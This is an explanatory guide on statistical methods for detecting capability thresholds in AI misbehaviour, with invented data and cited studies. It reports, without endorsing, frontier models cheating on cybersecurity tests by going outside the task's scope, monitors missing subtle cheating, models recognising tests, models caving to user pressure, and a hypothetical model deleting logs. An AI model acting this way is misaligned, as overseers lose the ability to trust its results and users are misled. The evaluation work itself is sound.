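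Accumulated local effects also have limits. The curve in the invented example is flat between 140 and 145, where the observed rate jumps from 2% to 14%, because this tree attributes that jump to release date. No plot can recover information that the fitted tree doesn't contain. The curve is also centred on zero, so it shows changes in the rate but not its level, and can't give a 10% crossing by itself. Accumulated local effects also require enough observations in each interval. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals per predictor, more than twice the number of models in the invented dataset.

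Correlated predictors can also make importance rankings misleading. Breiman measured importance by shuffling one predictor at a time and recording how much the error rose. In a diabetes dataset, adding the second-ranked predictor to the top-ranked one cut the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that different importance measures often give drastically different results when predictors are highly correlated. A forest that ranks capability above release date is therefore weak evidence that capability drives the behaviour.

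### Behaviours that need two things at once

Forests are more useful when a behaviour depends on a combination of factors. Suppose an AI model deletes log files in 30% of runs if it has a capability index above 140 and access to a file system, and in 2% of runs otherwise. A tree can describe this with one cut on capability and, among the more capable models, one on file system access, even if the evaluator didn't suspect the combination in advance.

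Partial dependence would partly hide the result. If half the models at every capability level have file access, the curve for capability rises from 2% to only 16% and never reaches 20%. The evaluator should draw separate curves for models with and without file access.

A GAM can approximate this pattern quite well even without an interaction term. When fitted in log-odds to equal numbers of runs for each combination, it predicts 28% for capable models with tools, about 4% for models with only one of the two, and 0.4% for models with neither. With 50 runs per model, it would be hard to tell these predictions from the true rates. A forest has a clearer advantage when one factor reverses the effect of another, for example if capability makes a behaviour more common under one training method and less common under another. But every cut divides the remaining data, so with eight models, two rounds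 of cuts leave an average of two models per leaf.

### Beyond the strongest model

Evaluators often want to know how the next, stronger model will perform. A forest can't help with that, because its prediction is always a weighted average of rates in its training data. *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) gives this as the reason that forests cannot extrapolate. In the invented data, the forest predicts 28.8% for a model at 165, the same as for one at 155. The broken line in the rate continues the rise to about 55%, and the straight line in log-odds to about 66%, though both predictions could also be far off.

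The forest's estimate is too low even at 155, where the observed rate is 34%, because about a third of the trees were fit without data from the strongest AI model. An evaluator looking for the point where the estimate crosses 30% would not find one. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) describes the same bias near the edges of the data and notes that forests look more like step functions in small datasets.

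Fitting straight lines can reduce this bias. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) uses the forest only to weight the observations, then fits a weighted straight line around the point of interest. With the weights from the invented forest and no further penalty, the line predicts 33.7% at 155 and about 54% at 165. The second prediction again relies on the assumption that the rise continues.

Other methods fit lines within the trees. Masini and Medeiros (2025), in *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*, fit a linear regression in each leaf and choose the cuts that minimize the regressions' squared error. They use one half of each subsample to grow a tree and the other half to fit its lines, so the same noise doesn't affect both. They want to let the effect of one variable depend on others; for example, the effect of capability could depend on the developer or the training method. They require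 the two sets of variables not to overlap.

The shape of the leaves affects where a tree cuts. When the same cutting rule is applied to capability alone, with a straight line on each side, the best cut in the invented data moves from 147.5 to 137.5, with a squared error of 8.0. The cut at 142.5 is a close second, at 9.1. These cuts lie on either side of the breakpoint at 140, and they are almost equally good because the AI model at 140 fits both the flat line and the rising one. A tree with one such cut is nearly the same as segmented regression, except that its lines don't have to meet.

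### What tree ensembles have predicted about language models

Researchers have used forests and boosted trees to predict benchmark scores from facts about a language model. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks, covering 51 models from six families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. They predicted scores from the model's family and parameter count, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

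When Ye and colleagues held out results at random, boosted trees had a root mean square error below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is fairly easy because the training data often include the same model on the same task with a different number of examples. When they held out whole model families and tasks together, the share of variation explained by their best predictor, a neural network, fell from 95% to 86%. Boosted trees lost more accuracy than the network.

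Even an error of 0.05 is large for locating a threshold. Where the invented rate rises by 2.1 percentage points per index point, an error of five percentage points moves a level crossing by more than two index points. It would also hide an onset, because detecting one requires telling 2% from 4%. Ye and colleagues also found that larger models were harder to predict and that the predictors often overestimated scores. In several cases the neural network predicted a sudden new ability that didn't appear, which amounts to a false threshold.

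*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used boosted trees to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It compared predictions based only on parameter count and amount of training data with predictions that also used the model's architecture and the makeup of its training data. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, for some of the benchmarks. The log-linear fit in the table is a simple formula that uses only parameter count and amount of training data.

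| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Log-linear fit, scale only | Boosted trees, scale only | Boosted trees, all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples) | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (completing a passage) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

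Adding the other predictors reduced the error on every benchmark Liu and colleagues tested, by between 3% and 28%. For an evaluator looking for thresholds, the switch from the log-linear fit to trees is at least as interesting, because both models use the same information. That switch cut the error by almost half on GSM8K and by more than half on MMLU. This would be expected if scores stay near the bottom until models reach a certain scale and then climb, but other curved relationships could also produce it. Liu and colleagues didn't estimate where any climb begins. They note that TruthfulQA scores seem to fall and then rise with scale, the pattern behind Amin's critical model size, but they don't locate the turning point.

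Liu and colleagues did find something like a threshold in their trees for a different variable, the share of computer code in a model's training data. Above about 20–25% code, the trees predicted better programming scores and worse scores on language tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained several small models with different shares of code, and the results largely agreed with the trees' predictions. Such experiments are a good way to check a threshold found in observational data, but an evaluator can seldom afford to train new models at chosen levels of capability.

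Liu and colleagues say that their approach favours interpolation, or prediction within the range of scale already observed. They also assigned models to test groups at random, so the training data could include models closely related to the one whose score the trees predicted. A low error under those conditions doesn't show that the trees would have predicted a new ability in a larger model from a family not in the training data.

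## How can confounding or the choice of metric create a false threshold?

Suppose the three strongest models in the invented dataset are also the only ones trained to reason at length before answering. Two explanations would then fit the rates. The unwanted behaviour may begin at a capability index of about 140, as the broken line suggests, or it may come from reasoning training, which divides the models at the same place.

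The second explanation can be fitted with a constant rate of 2.0% for the five weakest models, a jump at reasoning training and a slope among the three reasoning models, whose fitted rates are 13.3%, 23.3% and 33.3%. This fit has a residual sum of squares of 10.7, compared with 11.2 for the best broken line, which also has three parameters. When fitted to the counts instead of the rates, both have a deviance of 2.9. The two explanations fit about equally well, but only the broken line contains a capability threshold. Under the second explanation, a model without reasoning training would stay at 2% however capable it became.

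More runs of the same eight models would hardly help distinguish the two explanations. The line through the three reasoning models, extended downward, meets the 2% baseline at 139.3. Had it met the baseline anywhere between 140 and 145, the two explanations would have predicted identical rates for all eight models, and no number of runs could have separated them. A ninth model at 150 without reasoning training could easily do so, because the broken line predicts a rate of 23% for it and the rival explanation predicts 2%, or about 12 events in 50 runs against one.

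Reasoning training is a confounder here, a factor related to both capability and the behaviour. An evaluator can include both a breakpoint and a jump at reasoning training in the same regression, but every breakpoint from 140 to 145 then fits the invented data equally well. The data therefore determine the total rise but not how much of it to attribute to each cause. The estimated jump is 1.3 percentage points with the breakpoint at 140 and 11.3 points with it at 145.

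### Capability and release date

Release date is probably the most common confounder, because newer models tend to be more capable. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested how 60 models from 13 developers respond when a user keeps pushing. In one scene, a user who claims to teach mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Each scene has four user turns with fixed wording, and Parikh ran each model twice per scene. A model "folds" if it gives up the position that Parikh decided in advance it should keep.

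Newer and more capable models folded less. On the first three scenes, the fold rate had a rank correlation of −0.64 with Epoch's capabilities index and −0.67 with release date. But capability and release date were correlated at 0.92 across the 54 models with both values. Parikh therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing what a third can predict. The partial correlation of folding was −0.23 with capability (p = 0.097) and −0.10 with release date (p = 0.464). Neither is significant, and Parikh concludes that it can't be determined from the data whether newer models hold their position because they are more capable or just because they are newer.

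It would be a mistake to read −0.23 against −0.10 as a narrow win for capability. The partial correlation of folding with capability is

(*r*_fc − *r*_fd·*r*_cd) / √((1 − *r*_fd²)(1 − *r*_cd²))

where f is folding, c is capability and d is date. With correlations this high, the numerator is a small difference between two large numbers. Putting the three rounded correlations above into the formula gives −0.08 for capability and −0.27 for date, which reverses the order. The mismatch is probably due to models that have a release date but no index score. A date correlation of −0.62 instead of −0.67 would reproduce both of the reported values, so a change of 0.05 decides which factor looks more important.

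The same problem affects any regression that includes both variables. Only about 15% (1 − 0.92²) of the variation in capability rank is independent of release date, and the regression has to estimate the effect of capability from that part alone. This makes the standard error about two and a half times as large as it would be if the two variables were unrelated. Offsetting this increase would take about 350 models instead of 54.

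A generalized additive model has the same problem, even though it fits curves instead of two lines. If capability tracked date exactly, adding any curve to the capability term and subtracting the matching curve from the date term would leave every prediction unchanged. The wiggliness penalty would then select the combination that bends least, which may not be the true one. In a random forest, each cut uses whichever variable reduces the error more, even if the difference is slight. As a result, the tree in the earlier example attributed the jump between 140 and 145 to release date.

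Choosing different models helps. A small model released recently may be no more capable than a large one from two years earlier, and we can learn more about the separate effects of size and release date from a few such pairs than from many additional models that follow the usual trend.

### When the behaviour depends on the developer

For some behaviours there may be no capability trend to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try to cheat in tests where they have to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of the task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system that was not the target. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat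 on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI gave five models 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
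| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability. It thinks that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating. The figures fit that view, since the averages for OpenAI's models (12.7%) and Anthropic's (8.4%) differ by more than any two models from the same developer do. If an evaluator's capability measure ranked both Anthropic models below the three OpenAI models, this difference between developers would look like a rise in cheating with capability, and the reverse ranking would make it look like a fall.

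The result doesn't rule out a threshold at lower capability. All five models were at or near the frontier, so cheating could have begun among weaker models and then levelled off. The rates are also lower bounds, because the automatic monitor that labelled the runs can miss cases. If it misses more of the subtle cheating by stronger models, it could hide a real increase.

Undetected cheating can also raise a model's capability score. Measured capability and cheating would then be correlated even if more skilled models were no more likely to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published capability results, but an index built from many organisations' scores has no uniform check of this kind.

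### Training data, elicitation and test recognition

Two models with the same index score can have different training data. Amin partly attributed the differences in critical size between model families to training data. In the persuasion experiments, post-training changed the effect as much as a very large increase in compute would have. If developers change their data or post-training at about the time their models reach 140, the evaluator will see a threshold at 140.

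The evaluator can also create a false threshold by trying harder to elicit the behaviour from newer models. Suppose every model misbehaves in 2% of attempts. The evaluator gives the five weakest models one attempt per scenario, but gives the three strongest ten attempts and counts an event if any attempt shows the behaviour. The measured rate for the strongest models will be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, although all the models behave identically. Better prompts or additional tools for the newest models can have the same effect, and are harder to notice because no simple formula gives the size of their effect.

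A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this could invalidate the link between evaluation and deployment.

### Comparing models from the same developer

Comparing each model only with others from the same developer helps control for any differences in how developers train their models. Parikh subtracted each developer's average from its models' fold rates and capability scores, and the correlation was still −0.58. It was −0.65 for OpenAI, −0.60 for Anthropic and −0.39 for Google, but Meta's four models did not show the pattern. On six further scenes, which Parikh wrote later and preregistered as a replication, the within-developer correlation was −0.83. This is good evidence that the trend isn't just due to which companies built the stronger models. However, the comparison doesn't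 control for release date, because each company's newer models are also usually its more capable ones.

Model families whose members differ only in size are better in this respect, since the developer trains them on the same data at about the same time. But the evaluator may need a family that spans the threshold, and most families have only a few members. A threshold found in one family also may not apply to others, as the sixtyfold range in Amin's critical sizes shows.

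A related remedy is to include a developer term in the regression, which uses all the models in one fit. Each additional developer adds one parameter, so eight models from four developers would require three extra parameters before the regression estimated anything about capability. Developer terms can also explain a fair amount of the variation by chance. When Parikh shuffled the developer labels at random, they accounted for 16% of the variation between models on average, and for more than about 27% in one shuffle out of twenty. The real labels accounted for 27% in the first set of scenes, which was not quite significant.

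On the replication scenes the real labels accounted for 44%, with fold rates ranging from 7% for Anthropic to 58% for Meta. Much of this difference came from one scene, in which a nursing student wants to leave in the last semester to run an online shop. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in both runs of that scene, and seven of them folded nowhere else. Usually they warned the student twice and then apologised for the warnings. A developer term shifts a company's models by the same amount in every scene, so it can't represent a difference specific to one scene. The evaluator would need to check each scene separately or add an interaction between developer and scene.

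### Placebo outcomes

Another way to check a breakpoint is to repeat the search on an outcome that should not have one. Tchuente (2025) did this in *Too Big to Monitor?*, a study of nursing homes in the United States. The main outcome was the number of homes per county in a federal programme for persistently poor performers. Tchuente fitted a broken line to this outcome against the logarithm of the number of homes in the county, and found a bend with a largest F statistic of 508.5. The paper reports the bend at about seven homes, but its breakpoint of 2.20 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to nine.

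Tchuente then ran the same search on the share of non-profit homes and the share of government homes. It found breakpoints for both, but at a county size of only two or three homes and with a modest improvement in fit. A second placebo kept the original outcome and replaced county size with the share of for-profit homes. The best break was at a share of about 90%, with small slopes on both sides. Tchuente concludes that the threshold in county size is not an artefact of the method.

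These placebos are less reassuring than they seem, because they are shares and the main outcome is a count. Suppose every home had the same 1% chance of being in the programme. Counties with 5, 10, 20 and 40 homes would then average 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 homes in the programme. Each doubling is an equal step on a logarithmic axis, but the increase in the count gets larger each time. A broken line fitted to these averages would therefore bend, even though county size doesn't affect any home's chance of being in the programme. A share wouldn't grow with county size in this way, so a placebo based on shares can't detect the problem. The number of non-profit homes would have been a better placebo.

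In general, a placebo outcome has to share the suspected flaw of the real outcome. An evaluator who suspects a change in the test setup could look for a break in the share of runs that end in a technical failure. If that share also jumps between 140 and 145, the threshold for misbehaviour is suspect. Finding no jump is weaker evidence that the threshold is real. In the example with reasoning training, technical failures could stay constant even if the training caused the entire rise in misbehaviour.

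### Checkpoints of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing checkpoints from one run removes most of the confounders discussed so far, because they share a developer, an architecture and a source of data, and the evaluator can test them all in the same way. If the developer of the invented models had kept checkpoints from before and after reasoning training, comparing them would show directly whether that training caused a jump.

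Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used checkpoints to study induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence. After reading "A B" once, a model with this ability predicts "B" the next time it sees "A". Howe measured both this ability and an earlier internal sign of it, a component that attends to the preceding token (a word or part of a word). In all five series of public Pythia checkpoints examined, the internal sign was already strong after 1.07 billion training tokens, when the ability was almost absent. At the next stage, about 2.1 billion tokens, the measure of the ability had risen from 0.02 to 9.7 nats, a unit of log-probability.

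The internal sign also came before the ability in two generations of OLMo models, which another organisation trained on different data. In the first generation, the sign appeared at 8 billion tokens and the ability at 12 billion. In the second, they appeared at 1 billion and 21 billion. Public checkpoints can be so far apart that the ability in the second generation could have started anywhere between those two points.

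The public Pythia series offer only one run for each training configuration, and all five acquired the ability at the same token count, so an evaluator can't tell how much the onset varies between runs that differ only by chance. To find out, Howe trained 30 very small models that were identical except for their random seed, the number that sets the initial values and the order of the data. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The internal sign came a median of 975 steps earlier and predicted the order in which the runs acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, had the same correlation but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

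As a control, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, to see whether the internal sign would still appear. It appeared in none of these ten runs in a simple artificial language, but in all ten in a second language, where attending to the preceding token was useful for another reason. This shows that a sign which always precedes an ability in one setting can appear without it in another. Combining the sign with a direct measure of behaviour removed the false alarms.

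The threshold in training steps did not carry over between settings either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the warning period 2.3 times as long. A ratio worked better. Across 80 runs, the sign typically appeared 84% of the way to the ability, and that rule correctly predicted all five new runs. Howe doesn't know why the ratio is so stable. The preprint covers one ability, models of up to about a billion parameters, and an internal sign researchers already knew to look for. For most dangerous behaviours nobody knows such a sign, and a behaviour that arises only in post-training wouldn't appear in pretraining checkpoints.

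### All-or-nothing scoring

Even without confounders, the scoring rule can create a false threshold. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. If errors at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time passes 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step it passes 11%, and at 50% it passes about 0.1%.

The table shows eight more invented models, whose success rate per step rises by exactly six percentage points from each model to the next:

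| Capability index (invented) | Success rate per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 130 | 62% | 0.8% |
| 135 | 68% | 2.1% |
| 140 | 74% | 4.9% |
| 145 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 150 | 86% | 22.1% |
| 155 | 92% | 43.4% |

The values in the middle column lie on a straight line. Those in the right-hand column look much like the original invented data, and a broken line with a flat left segment fits them far better than a straight line does, with a residual sum of squares of 32 instead of 449. The estimated breakpoint is 142.7, although nothing special happens to the models' skill there.

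In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Their appendix listed 137 of these abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in an explanation *Emergence* also quotes, that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They argued that metrics which change in proportion to the model's skill show smooth, predictable progress from the same outputs.

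A pass mark can also create a false threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a test score that grows smoothly with a model's scale *s*, as *a*·log *s* + *b*, where a model passes if its score exceeds τ. The pass rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the scale where *a*·log *s* + *b* = τ. If each tenfold increase in scale adds ten points to the score, raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 moves the apparent threshold to models ten times as large.

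None of this makes all-or-nothing scoring wrong, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't tell researchers to stop using such metrics. If a cyberattack does harm only when all ten steps succeed, the right-hand column is the one that matters, and its 10% crossing at about 144.5 is a real level crossing. But it would be a mistake to read the bend at 142.7 as the point where the models acquired a new skill. The success rate per step is also more useful for forecasting. An evaluator who had tested only the four weakest models would have seen the pass rate rise only to 2%, but could have predicted much higher pass rates from the steady rise in success per step.

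The metric also includes the definition of an event. In scenes where a user wants encouragement for a bad plan, Parikh counted a model as folding even if it only took back its warning. Counting only actual endorsements left the correlation with capability at −0.67, so the trend doesn't depend on that choice. The selection of scenes could matter more. Parikh kept only those replication scenes on which a trial group of eleven models disagreed, because a scene on which every model holds can't reveal a difference. Selecting scenes this way is sensible for comparing developers, but it makes it very likely that the rate will change somewhere within the tested range.

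### Do sudden jumps survive smoother scoring?

Certain abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a specific value, whether or not the metric is continuous, according to a 2024 reply to Schaeffer and colleagues quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) tested 56 models with a continuous score based on the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. Progress on questions about Persian became smooth under this score, but scores on arithmetic and on the MMLU exam questions still rose sharply beyond a certain amount of training compute.

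Wu and Lo argue that averaging over all questions hides two opposite trends. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, performance on hard questions first fell with scale and then rose, in a U shape. On easy questions it rose, fell and then rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out among smaller models, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.18, and gave a higher probability to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". A model has to interpret the sentence fairly well to make this mistake, which could explain why performance on hard questions falls before it rises.

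An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a flat stretch in the overall rate that nothing is changing. Wu and Lo fitted the separate trends to models below the threshold and used them to forecast the rise, with some success on three datasets. However, they located the threshold by eye and used its position to decide which models to include in the fit. An evaluator making a real forecast wouldn't know where the threshold was.

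Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, partly disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But a researcher who trains one model per size, as is usual, may see a sudden jump if one model fails and the next larger one succeeds, even though other seeds gave a smooth trend across the same sizes.

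An invented example shows how far this can move a threshold. Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning a skill. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump falls between the second and third sizes 23% of the time, and in each of the other two gaps 15% of the time. Its position is mostly luck, and further tests of the same four models would show the jump in the same place.

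The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced pass or fail with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule didn't create the groups. In the addition task, they found a real threshold at three layers or two attention heads per layer, the size at which the first models succeeded. The most common outcome changed from failure to success only at a larger size. An evaluator looking at one model per size would therefore probably place the threshold too high, which would matter if the skill were dangerous.

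The amount of relevant training data had much the same effect as model size. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times the size reliably reached that level at 10%. An apparent size threshold can therefore move when a developer changes the training data, even if the behaviour being tested stays the same.

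More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, changed abruptly at the same time, and took this as evidence of a real reorganisation in the model. The measures are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

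### Stretching the capability axis

The units of the capability axis can also create or remove a corner. Epoch's index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. A different curve shape could rank the models in nearly the same order but space them differently, and it is hard to tell from test scores which spacing is right.

Epoch's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon makes it possible to try another scale. Call the time horizon of the weakest invented model 1. The eight models then lie at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Nothing has changed about their behaviour or their order, but a straight line now fits the event rates quite well:

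| Fit to the invented rates | Capability index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Residual sum of squares, straight line | 257.9 | 48.6 |
| Residual sum of squares, broken line | 11.2 | 48.5 |
| Breakpoint, as an index value | 139.8 | about 125 |
| 10% crossing of the better fit, as an index value | 143.7 | 145.0 |

The broken lines have a flat left segment. On the time-horizon scale, the breakpoint barely improves the fit, so there is no longer any reason to report one. Among the weaker models, the straight line's largest error is at 140, where it predicts a rate of 5.7% and the evaluator observed 2%. In 50 runs, that is about three expected events and one observed.

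The choice of scale can affect the estimated onset because the evaluator doesn't know whether the true rate is exactly flat among the weaker models. If it is exactly 2% for every model up to 140 and then starts to rise, the onset is at the same model on any scale. But on the time-horizon scale, the five weakest models fall within the first eighth of the axis, where a steady rise would add only about four percentage points. Five events in 250 runs can't easily rule out a rise that small.

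A change from one rising slope to a steeper one is weaker evidence of a threshold, because uneven units in the index alone can produce it. Suppose the rate rises steadily with the models' true skill, but the index uses a new set of benchmarks above 140, where each point represents twice as much skill as a point below. The rate will appear to rise twice as fast above 140, and segmented regression will find a breakpoint there because the benchmarks changed.

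An evaluator can check for this by refitting the curve with the logarithm of the horizontal scale, its exponential, or the models' rank order. They can also report the models on either side of a crossing along with the crossing's index value. "The rate passes 10% between these two models" is true on every scale that keeps the models in the same order, and stays true when Epoch revises the index.

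## How do few models and few runs affect the estimate?

A statement like "the rate passes 10% between these two models" is useful only if the two models are close together and their rates are reasonably certain. An evaluator may have wide gaps between models, too few runs of each model, or too few distinct scenarios. Running the same tests more often helps only with the second problem.

### A gap between models

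If the evaluator had never tested the invented models at 140 and 145, the other six would leave a gap from 135 to 150. A broken line with a flat left segment would then have a baseline of 2% and pass exactly through the rates at 150 and 155.

| Estimate (invented data) | All eight models | Without 140 and 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | 139.8 | 141.7 |
| 95% interval, equal noise | 138 to 142 | 129 to 146 |
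| 95% interval, binomial noise | 136 to 144 | 125 to 148 |
| 10% crossing, broken line | 143.7 | 145.0 |
| 10% crossing, straight line in log-odds | 143.5 | 142.6 |
| 10% crossing, joining neighbouring points | 143.3 | 140.0 |

The breakpoint estimate moves by less than two index points, but with equal noise, the 95% interval is about four times as wide.

Having fewer data points explains only part of this; which models are missing matters much more. If the evaluator drops the two weakest models instead, the breakpoint stays at 140 and the interval is 137.7 to 142.5, almost the same as with all eight.

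The level crossing also becomes less reliable. With all eight models, the three methods in the table agree on the 10% crossing to within half an index point. Without the models at 140 and 145, their estimates differ by five points, because each method fills the gap with a different curve. A level crossing is more reliable than an onset only if the evaluator has tested models close to the crossing on both sides.

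### What zero events can rule out

If a model misbehaves at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, an evaluator who does 50 runs has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing the behaviour entirely.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when no events occur. Setting (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ equal to 5% gives *p* = 5.8%, so the invented model at 125, which had no events, could still misbehave in about one run in 17. This bound is approximately 3/*n*. Wilson's formula gave 7% because that figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

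| Runs without an event | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour | Chance of missing a 0.1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 60% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% |

Detecting an onset takes more runs than ruling out a high rate, because the evaluator has to distinguish a small rise from the baseline. The evaluator would need about 1,100 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 runs of each, the expected difference is only one event.

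### More runs or more models?

More runs pin down the rate of the model being tested. They can't show whether that model is typical of others with the same capability. Because training data and developers differ, the true rates will scatter around any curve. If this scatter has a standard deviation of τ, the typical distance between a measured rate and the curve is

total error = √(τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

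If the rate is 10% and the scatter is 5 percentage points, then with 50 runs the noise from the runs alone is 4.2 points and the total error is 6.6 points. With 500 runs, the noise falls to 1.3 points, but the total error falls only to 5.2. Even with unlimited runs, the total error would be 5 points.

The evaluator could instead spend the 500 runs on ten models of similar capability, with 50 runs each. The error of their average rate would be 6.6/√10, or 2.1 points. For a fixed number of runs, it is always better to spread them over more models if adding a model costs nothing. In practice, each model has a setup cost, and the best number of runs per model is

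*n* = √((cost of adding a model / cost of one run) × *p*(1 − *p*)/τ²)

If adding a model costs as much as 100 runs, the example gives 60 runs per model, or 300 if the scatter is 1 point instead of 5.

τ is unknown, but an evaluator can estimate it from how much more the rates scatter around the fitted curve than the runs alone would explain. The invented rates scatter less than the runs would explain, which suggests no extra variation, but eight models are too few to be confident. If a binomial fit ignores real extra scatter, its interval will be too narrow, and more runs will make it narrower still.

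A table can also list more entries than there are distinct models. The forecasting study *Is Capability a Liability?* listed one Mistral Large model under two names, and two of its Grok entries differed only in a setting. Grouping the 28 models by release left 16 groups. The study's main finding, that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts in a simulated world, held with one model per group. But removing the three Mistral entries weakened a similar result for measles cases, with the correlation between capability and accuracy 16 weeks ahead going from −0.40 to −0.20.

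### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The bound of 5.8% also assumes that the 50 runs are independent. Suppose they consist of ten runs in each of five scenarios, and the scenario fully determines whether the model misbehaves. The evaluator then has only five independent observations. Seeing no misbehaviour in five randomly drawn scenarios is compatible with misbehaviour in up to 45% of all scenarios.

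Runs of the same scenario are usually partly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *n* is the total number of runs, the effective number of runs is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 50 runs give about as much information as nine independent runs. In Parikh's tests, seven OpenAI models folded in both runs of one scene and never in any other scene, so the second run added almost no information.

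In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how much a threshold depends on the choice of scenario. They gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items each string contained. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. This is a threshold in task difficulty for one model, rather than in capability across models, but the statistical problem is similar.

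Dai and Fan tested each model once at every length and fitted two constant success rates to the results, one above 50% up to some length and one below 50% beyond it. They declared a threshold only if two rates gave a better BIC than one. They did not base the threshold on the first wrong answer, which was an isolated slip in 284 of 296 measurements.

The estimates varied more between repeated scans than the interval from one scan suggested. Most rescans agreed to within several percent, but a single scan could differ from the others by 20 to 30%. Changing the items affected the estimates far more. One model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas but only up to 19 with section signs, a difference that repeating the scan with commas would not have revealed.

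Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in the logarithm of counting capacity, and the way of writing the items explained 6%. The rest came from noise and interactions between the two. But among six models whose capacities were within a factor of three of each other, the shares were 39% and 30%. The models on either side of a capability threshold are usually similar too, so the choice of scenarios could matter nearly as much as the difference between the models.

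### When the slope has no finite estimate

Some abilities are nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose the five weakest invented models failed a task in all 50 runs and the three strongest passed in all 50. An evaluator might try to fit a straight line in log-odds, which is ordinary logistic regression. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits, with zero as a perfect score. For a curve centred on 142.5, it is

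- −7.9 with a slope of 1 per index point,
- −0.67 with a slope of 2, and
- −0.0045 with a slope of 4.

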